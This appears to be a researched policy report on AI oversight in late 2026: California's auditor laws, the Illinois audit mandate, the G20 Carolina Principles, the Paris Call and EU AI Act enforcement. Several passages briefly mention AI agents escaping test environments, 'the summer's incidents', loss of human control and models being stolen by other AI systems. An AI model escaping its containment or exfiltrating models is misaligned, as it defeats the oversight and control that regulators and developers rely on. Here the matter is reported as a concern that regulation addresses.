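An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee listed several other bills that had lost their audit requirements or failed, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and what standards they should use.

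SB 813 and AB 1405 set some of those rules but do not require any AI developer to hire an auditor. SB 1119, the law on companion chatbots, requires audits, but they cover child safety.

#### Who may audit and who approves them

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A company, nonprofit, university or individual can apply. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they plan to use.

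Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the agency must develop the criteria by 1 January 2028, but Newsom's executive order on independent verification moved the target to May 2027. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

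AB 1405 applies more widely and creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits information about its services, credentials and methods. Registration is not a judgement of quality, and the agency publishes the information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

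#### What auditors examine

A covered AI audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For a large frontier developer, the audit could check whether staff ran every safety test the developer promised in its framework. Verification organisations can also assess the risks of a model itself. SB 813 does not require them to do compliance audits.

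The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* requires an auditor's report to give the results and evidence, suggest fixes where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its internal safety rules. The report must also disclose anything the auditor could not examine. This matters because neither law gives auditors a right to see a company's models or records, so their access depends on what the company agrees to.

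#### Who sees the result

The auditor must give the report to the company it audited, but neither law requires the company to publish it or send it to the state. Verification organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their own methods, funding and governance, but these reports don't have to include what they found at each company.

California's agency is therefore mainly a supervisor of auditors, unlike the EU's AI Office, which has powers to examine models itself.

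#### What a developer gains or risks

If a company is sued over harm from its AI, SB 813 makes an audit that followed a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit could help show that the company was careful, but the company could still lose.

The same rule could hurt a developer that ignored its auditor. If the audit report warned of a weak safeguard and the company released the model anyway, people suing the company would probably try to obtain the report. Companies may therefore hesitate to commission a thorough audit, although SB 813 says that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

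An audit can also help a company answer questions from customers and insurers, but the company cannot advertise a favourable result as state approval of its model.

### Audit laws in other states

SB 813 may make California the first state to create a permanent system for designating the organisations that do independent AI checks. Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia passed laws on such checks earlier in 2026, so *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, is too broad in calling SB 813 the first such law in the nation.

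Lists of these laws differ. WilmerHale groups California with Connecticut and Virginia, while the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups it with Illinois and Virginia. Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia have very different laws.

| State | Law | Must developers have an audit? | Who selects the auditor? | What happens afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
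| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer; the state designates or registers auditors | The developer receives the report, and a court may consider the audit |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, under rules on competence and independence | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| Connecticut | SB 5 and HB 5222 | No, it is a pilot | The state approves up to five verifiers | A verified company gets evidence it can use in civil lawsuits |
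| Virginia | HB 797 and SB 384 | No | Nobody yet; a state commission is studying the subject | The commission recommends legislation |

Illinois has the strictest law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. It copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds for computation and revenue.

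The audits begin on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises and forbid them to take copies. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must send the redacted report to the state attorney general and emergency agency.

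A large developer covered by SB 53 will almost certainly also fall under the Illinois law if it develops, deploys or operates its model there. Most large AI companies will therefore need an annual audit, even though California does not require one. Because the two states' duties are so similar, the published Illinois reports could also show whether a company is following the framework it wrote for California.

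Connecticut's pilot is closer to California's system. Under it, companies can choose to have their products verified against the state's safety goals, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Connecticut's governor signed the pilot into law as part of SB 5, and HB 5222 replaced it with a very similar version, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

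### Whether outside audits work

The main argument for audits is that the public cannot check what AI companies report about themselves. Under SB 53 a company writes its own framework, assesses its own models and summarises the results. It can redact the published documents, and its reports on incidents and internal use are confidential. The attorney general can punish a misleading statement but first has to learn that it is misleading, probably from a whistleblower.

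Outsiders can sometimes find problems just by using a product. The Assembly committee gives the example of Twitter users who noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. But outsiders can't tell from using a product whether its developer guards unreleased model weights or ran a test it promised. An auditor could check both if the developer gave it access.

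Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The committee reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders, and for government to block the release of models that fall short of high standards.

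This argument supports the Illinois law better than California's. A California developer that expects a bad result can decline an audit or keep the report private. The public would then learn only what the company must disclose in its transparency report about the role of outside evaluators.

#### Too few qualified auditors

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, told lawmakers that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, warned that the field was still developing and that audits were costly, according to *AB 1405*, a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Latham & Watkins agrees that qualified auditors are scarce, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience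 or independence.

Supporters can reply that the shortage will last as long as nobody has a reason to hire auditors. The Illinois mandate creates demand for them and gives firms about 18 months to prepare. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies with experience in cybersecurity audits could learn the work in time.

Illinois will require its first audits a year before California has to open its register of auditors, so some of the first auditors may have little experience and no state registration. Independence rules also limit who can do the audits. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone who had a major role in the work under audit as the company's employee during the previous 12 months, and many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them.

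#### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. California and Illinois both let developers pay their auditors, but forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work, and bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the company they are auditing during the audit.

These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but auditors still have an incentive to be lenient because a developer can replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one the following year. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, which would weaken the financial tie between an auditor and any one company, but neither California law provides such funding.

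Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, and the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, argues that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud was exposed. The example also supports the critics, because fear of losing its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving false accounts. Investors also eventually find out when a company has run out of money, whereas a weak AI safeguard might go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

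#### No settled standards

AI auditors have far fewer rules to check a company against than accountants, who can compare its books with detailed accounting rules that many firms share. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI systems. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry. TechNet added that standards could conflict between states, raising costs without making anyone safer.

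The legislature dropped the commission. The final law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, the agency must follow existing audit standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, which answers much of the objection about duplication. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the earlier bill, had argued that standards outside the statute could more easily keep up with the technology.

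The change also left California without a required safety standard for the models themselves. An auditor can already check whether a company kept the promises set out in the framework, but it is harder to judge whether those promises are strict enough. A company that promised only one weak test and ran it properly could pass a compliance audit and still release a dangerous model.

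## What the G20 ministers agreed

The ministers who met in Chapel Hill issued two documents on 2 September 2026. The four-page Carolina Principles list 24 aims for policy on emerging technologies. The seven-page Innovation Ministerial Statement deals mainly with AI, and the first of its six parts, called "pillars", endorses the Principles.

The Carolina Principles cover emerging technologies in general and do not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although news reports treated them as an agreement about AI. The G20 ministers reasoned that governments face much the same questions with each new technology, such as how to attract investment and earn public trust, and can learn from how they handled older ones. The 24 aims in the Principles therefore apply to both delivery drones and chatbots, and each government has to work out for itself what they mean for AI.

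### From research to adoption

The Principles are arranged by stage, from laboratory research to everyday use of a technology. In Part I, on research, the ministers aim to fund basic research in ways that attract private money, cut the paperwork for government grants, and consult companies and universities about priorities. They also want researchers to preserve and share what they learn from abandoned projects, within the limits of privacy, security and intellectual property law.

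Part II covers the stage between a prototype and a product on sale. Its main tool is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company can test a product while exempt from some of the usual rules. The ministers suggest faster permits for pilot projects, because supervision lowers the risk. They also want governments to buy new technology to give it an early market. Evidence from the sandboxes should inform "the revision or development" of regulations, so the ministers expect the testing to lead to some new rules.

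Part III is about adoption. Six of its nine aims concern regulation, and the other three concern infrastructure, training and voluntary cooperation between countries.

### The clauses on regulation

Part III begins with the ministers' aim to apply each sector's existing rules to new technologies "where appropriate", since sector regulators know their field and already have enforcement powers. Under this approach, the medical device regulator would handle software that reads X-rays, and a country would not need a separate AI regulator to approve it. Because of the words "where appropriate", each government can decide when the approach fits.

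US officials quoted the next clause most. In it, the ministers aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. The clause favors existing law but still allows new law. To pass a new law on these terms, a legislature has to find a problem that is new in some way and that existing law handles badly, and no outside body checks whether the legislature was right.

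The word "adequately" makes the clause looser. For example, a country's fraud law might already cover scams in which an AI system imitates a relative's voice, but prosecutors might rarely manage to prove such cases. Existing law would then arguably not address the scam adequately, so a new law could still fit the clause. The ministerial statement, which summarises the Principles, omits the word and refers to considerations that existing frameworks "cannot address". A new law on voice scams would be harder to justify under that wording.

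Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, cited commercial drones as a technology that needed new rules. He said at the closing press conference that existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone deliveries, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). Kratsios thus accepted that a new use could justify new regulation even in aviation, which was already one of the most heavily regulated industries.

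The remaining clauses on regulation are also open to more than one reading:

- Governments should give companies clarity by relying on existing law "where possible". Where it does not fit neatly, regulators should have the flexibility to choose another route, which should then stay stable and predictable.
- Standards should set a result and leave the method open. A standard could limit how often a system makes a certain error, for instance, without prescribing how engineers prevent it.
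- Governments should update rules that are "no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology. A rule can be badly calibrated because it is too strict or because it is too weak, and the clause covers both.
- Regulators should consider the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits that people lose while they wait for a product. This is only one consideration "among other factors".

The clause on opportunity cost comes closest to the Trump administration's general view of regulation. A health regulator that followed it would consider both how many patients a diagnostic tool might harm and how many might go without its benefits during another year of tests, as many regulators already do.

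US officials can quote the preamble's appeal to "all levels of government" to state governments. The appeal also implies that states and cities have a legitimate part in making technology policy, and the ministers did not ask national governments to override them. According to the preamble, members should apply the Principles "in a flexible manner" that takes account of their own legal systems and circumstances.

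Kratsios took the same view when he opened the meeting. According to a report by Turkey's Anadolu news agency, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026), he said that adopting the Principles meant accepting that countries had common goals and could share principles for reaching them, not harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators. Because he was the text's main sponsor, a government that keeps a different system of regulation can quote him in its defence.

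### The six pillars of the ministerial statement

The first pillar, on policy frameworks, is the political core of the G20 statement. The ministers warn that "outdated or inflexible" regulation can unintentionally restrict innovation, and say that governments should deliberately design policy to promote it. They then summarise the three parts of the Carolina Principles and promise to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the Principles. This is a weak commitment, because a government could reject half of the Principles and still claim that they had informed its policy.

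The pillar also contains language that supporters of regulation can use. The ministers want adoption to be "human-centric" and "trustworthy", and they want policy to maximise the benefits of technology "while protecting our peoples from risks". In the introduction, they endorse "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" where appropriate. This language makes it hard to present the first pillar as simply a call for deregulation, though the statement does not show which governments asked to include it.

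Under the second pillar, the ministers encourage governments to use AI in public services such as health care, education and disaster management. They favour trying a system on a small scale, measuring the results and expanding only what works. They also acknowledge the 2019 G20 AI Principles, so the Carolina Principles add to the G20's earlier work on AI rather than replacing it.

The third pillar covers skills and retraining. It introduces two more initiatives, the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact, which countries will pursue through voluntary partnerships with companies, schools and research institutions.

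The fourth pillar covers intellectual property. The main dispute is that AI developers want to train models on copyrighted books, music and journalism, while many rights holders want to be asked and paid. The ministers leave each member to settle this through its own legal process. They mention both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright, and note that these have helped balance the two sides' interests in some countries.

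Under the fifth pillar, technical standards should avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. The ministers also affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition in a free market. Few statements in the Carolina Principles are as close to the American position. However, letting consumers choose the most useful product does not protect people harmed by someone else's use of it.

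The sixth pillar covers supply chains. The ministers seek to address market barriers such as unnecessary rules that make companies keep data inside a country, and requirements that force them to hand over technology. American governments have complained for years that China forces foreign companies to hand over technology, so China's acceptance of the wording is notable. However, the pillar names no country, and China denies having such a policy.

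### What Washington asked for and what it got

US officials described their aims to reporters before and during the meeting. Rozen (2026), who saw Kratsios's prepared remarks, reported for Reuters that the United States would press members to avoid new AI rules. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that a White House official also said countries should not set up new organisations to oversee AI development. The table compares these aims with the two texts.

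| US aim | What the ministers agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules for AI | New regulation should focus on novel issues that existing law cannot adequately address | Partly met |
| New regulation only for "novel considerations" | Almost the same words, with added qualifications | Met |
| No new bodies to oversee AI | Neither text mentions new bodies | Not met |
| Investment in basic research | The first aim in Part I of the Principles | Met |
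| Stronger commercial prospects for new technology | Most of Part II of the Principles | Met |

Most of the US aims that appear in the texts were easy to agree on, since few governments object to funding research or helping companies sell their inventions. The US demand about new rules appears only as a preference with several exceptions.

The most informative result is that the ministers did not agree to the demand against new oversight bodies. They refer to regulators as people whom governments should consult and give flexibility, and they leave every member free to create a new regulator. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, had called the demand "procedural rather than substantive" and thought this made it effective, because a country without an AI regulator has nobody to write or enforce detailed rules.

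It is difficult to judge how hard the United States fought. Kratsios said on the first morning that the G20's Innovation Working Group had finalised the Principles within a few months, so the phrase about novel considerations was probably already in the agreed text when he urged ministers to accept it. The phrase's survival is therefore weak evidence of how much influence the United States had at the meeting. Negotiators may also have dropped the demand about oversight bodies earlier in the summer, or US officials may have raised it only in conversation.

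The ministers warned about inflexible rules, but neither document contains a general promise to refrain from regulation. Some accounts went further than the text. Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported that ministers had called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder companies' technological innovation.

The United States had not settled its own policy either. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised but not published a framework for reviewing some of the most advanced models before release. The administration was also debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers, even as it urged other governments not to create new AI regulators. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the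 ministers by video that he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

### The negotiators and their guests

The programme reflected the rivalry between the two hosts, the Department of Commerce and Kratsios's office. Kratsios led the first day, when Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke by video. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told Axios that he had wanted speakers "only in person", planned the second day around Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tom Brown of Anthropic and Alex Karp of Palantir. A White House spokesperson called the account of a split "fake news".

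The meeting gave the many executives who attended an unusual chance to argue the industry's case to ministers. Rozen and Whittington, also reporting for Reuters, noted that the US goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want either less regulation or a role in writing it. Musk said that the EU's technology policy "inhibits progress". Zuckerberg asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, whose core files anyone can download, while Meta was trying to lead in that market.

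Hassabis, by contrast, called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. The Principles do not include his request, and they mention testing mainly as a way to get products to market. The ministerial statement is a little closer to what he asked for, since its fifth pillar encourages members to advance "measurement science for AI", the study of how to measure what AI systems can do.

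The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the result. Its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, praised Lutnick and Kratsios for building consensus and said that "sensible regulatory frameworks" required cooperation with governments.

### What other governments wanted

China had the most developed alternative. It sent Yin Hejun, its minister of science and technology, and Jiang Chenghua, a vice minister of commerce. Kratsios told reporters on the first day that China had signed the Principles but did not give them a copy. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

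Jiang, by contrast, presented China's position at the meeting as support for a global AI governance system backed by broad consensus, with the United Nations (UN) as the main channel for setting standards, according to 第一财经's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. He also defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The Yicai report mentions the joint ministerial statement but not the Carolina Principles.

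Neither G20 text mentions the UN. Jiang wanted a global system of standards that was "open, fair and non-discriminatory", and the fifth pillar uses very similar words, but to describe market competition. The document includes some of each side's vocabulary.

Criticism also continued in China after it agreed. In the title of an opinion piece, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算*, 申 (2026) accused the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the Principles. The state-run site China.com.cn published the piece nine days after the meeting, though it is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than Jiang's speech. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also saw national interest in the project. He told Reuters that China's progress had made the administration keener to keep other countries using American technology.

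Before the meeting, a Canadian government spokesperson said the country planned to argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". Both texts repeatedly use the word "trustworthy", so Canada could claim some success, though other members may also have wanted that wording. The EU accepted the texts when its AI Act was already in force. Whether the Act conflicts with them is a separate legal and political question.

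Lutnick admitted that the talks had been difficult. He said at the end that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", but that this time they had dealt with the subjects under discussion. The many qualifications in the Principles help explain how they reached agreement, since a government that disliked a clause could usually accept it once it included the words "where appropriate".

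The United States had also changed its tactics. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and the United States refused to sign the joint statement. As host in Chapel Hill, it could start from its own draft. But other international bodies continued to raise AI risks. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

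### The Paris Call of 9 November

Two months later, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a text with a different emphasis. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, in Paris and online, and the Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

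The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office, named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and reported that others could still join. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

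OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither.

The Paris Call is about frontier models and names dangers that the Carolina Principles leave out, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The signatories made three main commitments.

The ministers agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. A standard format would help because two laboratories can now test for the same danger so differently that nobody can compare their results.

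In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way to shut down models they control, even during training or internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

Finally, the signatories want to share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. For example, a company whose AI agent had escaped a test could warn other developers before they ran a similar test. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but have not agreed to create a new organisation to run any of this.

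The Paris Call has no more legal force than the Carolina Principles, and its most demanding promises are similarly hedged. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could probably sign without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The criticism seems fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

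Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, all G20 members, joined the Paris Call after the G20 agreed the Carolina Principles. Joining was compatible with the Principles, which allow members to take part in international discussions, and loss of control over an AI system is plausibly a "novel consideration". Their signatures suggest that the four governments never regarded the Principles as a promise to leave frontier AI to existing law.

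### The UN's call for a global framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had been pressing for more regulation before the G20 meeting. "Innovation needs guardrails," he said in a speech at an AI dialogue in July. Gizmodo contrasted the speech with the American plans for Chapel Hill.

On 23 November Guterres went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This was nearly the opposite of what the White House official had wanted from the G20. But Guterres cannot impose a framework, and any agreement would depend on the same governments that had just called for national sovereignty over technology policy. China's support for the UN as the main channel for standards could help him, but the United States would be much harder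 to persuade.

The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and could use it much as the United States did in 2026. It wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The Miami summit

As of 5 December 2026, the G20's leaders had not yet met. Their summit in Doral, near Miami, was due to open on 14 December. Their personal representatives, known as sherpas, were due to hold a final round of talks from 10 to 12 December, which The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) describes as the last chance to narrow disagreements before the leaders arrive.

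Local experts told Ceballos (2026), for *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, that AI and Latin America could be major topics at the summit. Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect President Vladimir Putin of Russia, whose foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, would go instead. South Africa remained excluded.

The sherpas had several ways to handle the Carolina Principles. Leaders can endorse a ministerial text, "welcome" it, "take note" of it or leave it out, and diplomats treat the first three as descending degrees of support. The United States could try again to add a line against new oversight bodies, but it would need the agreement of France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had all signed the Paris Call a month earlier.

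## How the EU enforces the AI Act and whether audits have begun

No reliable source supports the claim that on-site audits under the AI Act began in early September 2026. The AI Office had sent written questions, and in early December the Commission was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The power to inspect records or systems on a company's premises belongs mainly to national authorities. Those authorities will also handle most enforcement of the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027.

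### The rules in force since August

On 2 August 2026 enforcement began for general-purpose models, transparency duties and prohibited practices, as the European Commission announced the next day.

The AI Act's strictest duties for models concern systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computer operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

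Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Until then, a company can keep selling a model from early 2025 with sparse documentation, but it can't do the same with that model's successor.

The transparency rules also apply to businesses that only use AI. 高 gives the example of a shop that must post a notice if it uses cameras to read customers' facial expressions and choose which advertisements to show them. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

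Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images to build recognition databases, and reading emotions in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The AI Omnibus, part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the August start of enforcement. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI inside products that other EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late.

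The delay covers much of the AI that makes decisions about people. Until the new date, makers of software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers do not have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Other laws, including EU data protection law, still apply to them.

Some users of high-risk systems will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission published a draft form for this assessment in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

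### The AI Office's powers over models

The AI Office has held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the European Commission calls these a first tool of choice, even now that it has formal powers. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out those powers, and Article 94 gives the companies procedural rights.

#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must already keep, plus any other information needed to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect a violation first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

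The AI Office may talk with a provider before the Commission sends it a request for information. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

#### Evaluations

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can use this power only if the information it has already requested is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

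The provider must then give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. In California, by contrast, auditors see only what the company agrees to show them. Experts could evaluate a model from their own offices, for example by spending weeks trying to make it write malicious software. The Commission must give reasons for requesting access, which a company can dispute if it thinks the request goes too far.

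#### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, subject only to the general condition that any measure under the article be necessary and appropriate.

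A discussion usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For example, a developer might promise to cut its test systems off from the internet. If the Commission accepted, it could close the matter without ordering anything.

#### Fines and the right to be heard

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules on models, ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or disregards an order. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine in every case is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a company that conceals a weak safeguard risks as large a fine as it would for the weakness itself. The lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%, which some summaries give for refused requests, applies to misleading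 answers to national authorities.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The amount has to reflect how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law. A provider is entitled to know the exact grounds for a decision and how to appeal. It has at least 10 working days to comment before the decision, unless the matter is urgent.

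None of these articles mentions a visit to a provider's offices, but the AI Office may be able to make one. The Act as passed in 2024 gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including inspection, over AI systems that run on the same company's model, such as a developer's own chatbot.

### What national authorities can inspect

National authorities will carry out most investigations under the Act, using the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. The regulation also covers goods such as toys and electrical equipment. It lets officials demand documents, carry out unannounced on-site inspections, enter business premises, take samples and order products off the market. The AI Act adds that authorities may inspect remotely, since much of the evidence about an AI system is on a server.

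The Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If an inspector heard that a call centre was using software to judge its workers' moods from their voices, the inspector could arrive without notice, see what appears on supervisors' screens and copy the records. Inspectors can't check a bank's credit-scoring tool against the high-risk rules until December 2027.

National authorities will also have a right to the data that developers used to train and test high-risk systems. They can ask for source code only if it is necessary and other ways of checking the system have failed or proved insufficient. The rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, allow authorities that lack the expertise to call on the Scientific Panel.

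Many governments were late in setting up these authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to 高, who cites the European Parliament's think tank. The figure is old, and it is an imperfect measure because a state could have inspectors at work before notifying the Commission, or notify it without hiring anyone. In November, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, so at least some had started.

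The Commission itself was cautious in August. It said that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

### The first requests for information

The most reliable date for the first requests is 24 August, because it comes from Mätzler, whose firm had direct experience of them.

The later dates reported for the requests are the dates they were announced. On 26 August a Commission spokesman confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, and the briefing followed on 1 September (AFP in The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

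The Commission has not given a more exact number than "more than 30". Accounts differ mainly on which companies received which questions. Nemko Digital says that selected developers of the most advanced models received security questions, and that more than 30 companies received separate copyright questions. Mätzler says that providers in general received requests, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. These accounts are compatible if the wider group received the basic questions and the leading developers received more.

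#### What the AI Office asked

The basic questions covered copyright and transparency, including the summary of training content. The extra questions covered the duties in Article 55, which applies to models with systemic risk. The AI Office asked how developers prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked what access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

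On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that another question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). After the summer's incidents, this was probably the most pressing question.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the phrase means a request that a company may decline to answer, but the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Mätzler reads the questions as a sign that the AI Office expected companies to have used the year without enforcement to work out whether their models pose systemic risk, draft the documents and appoint a representative.

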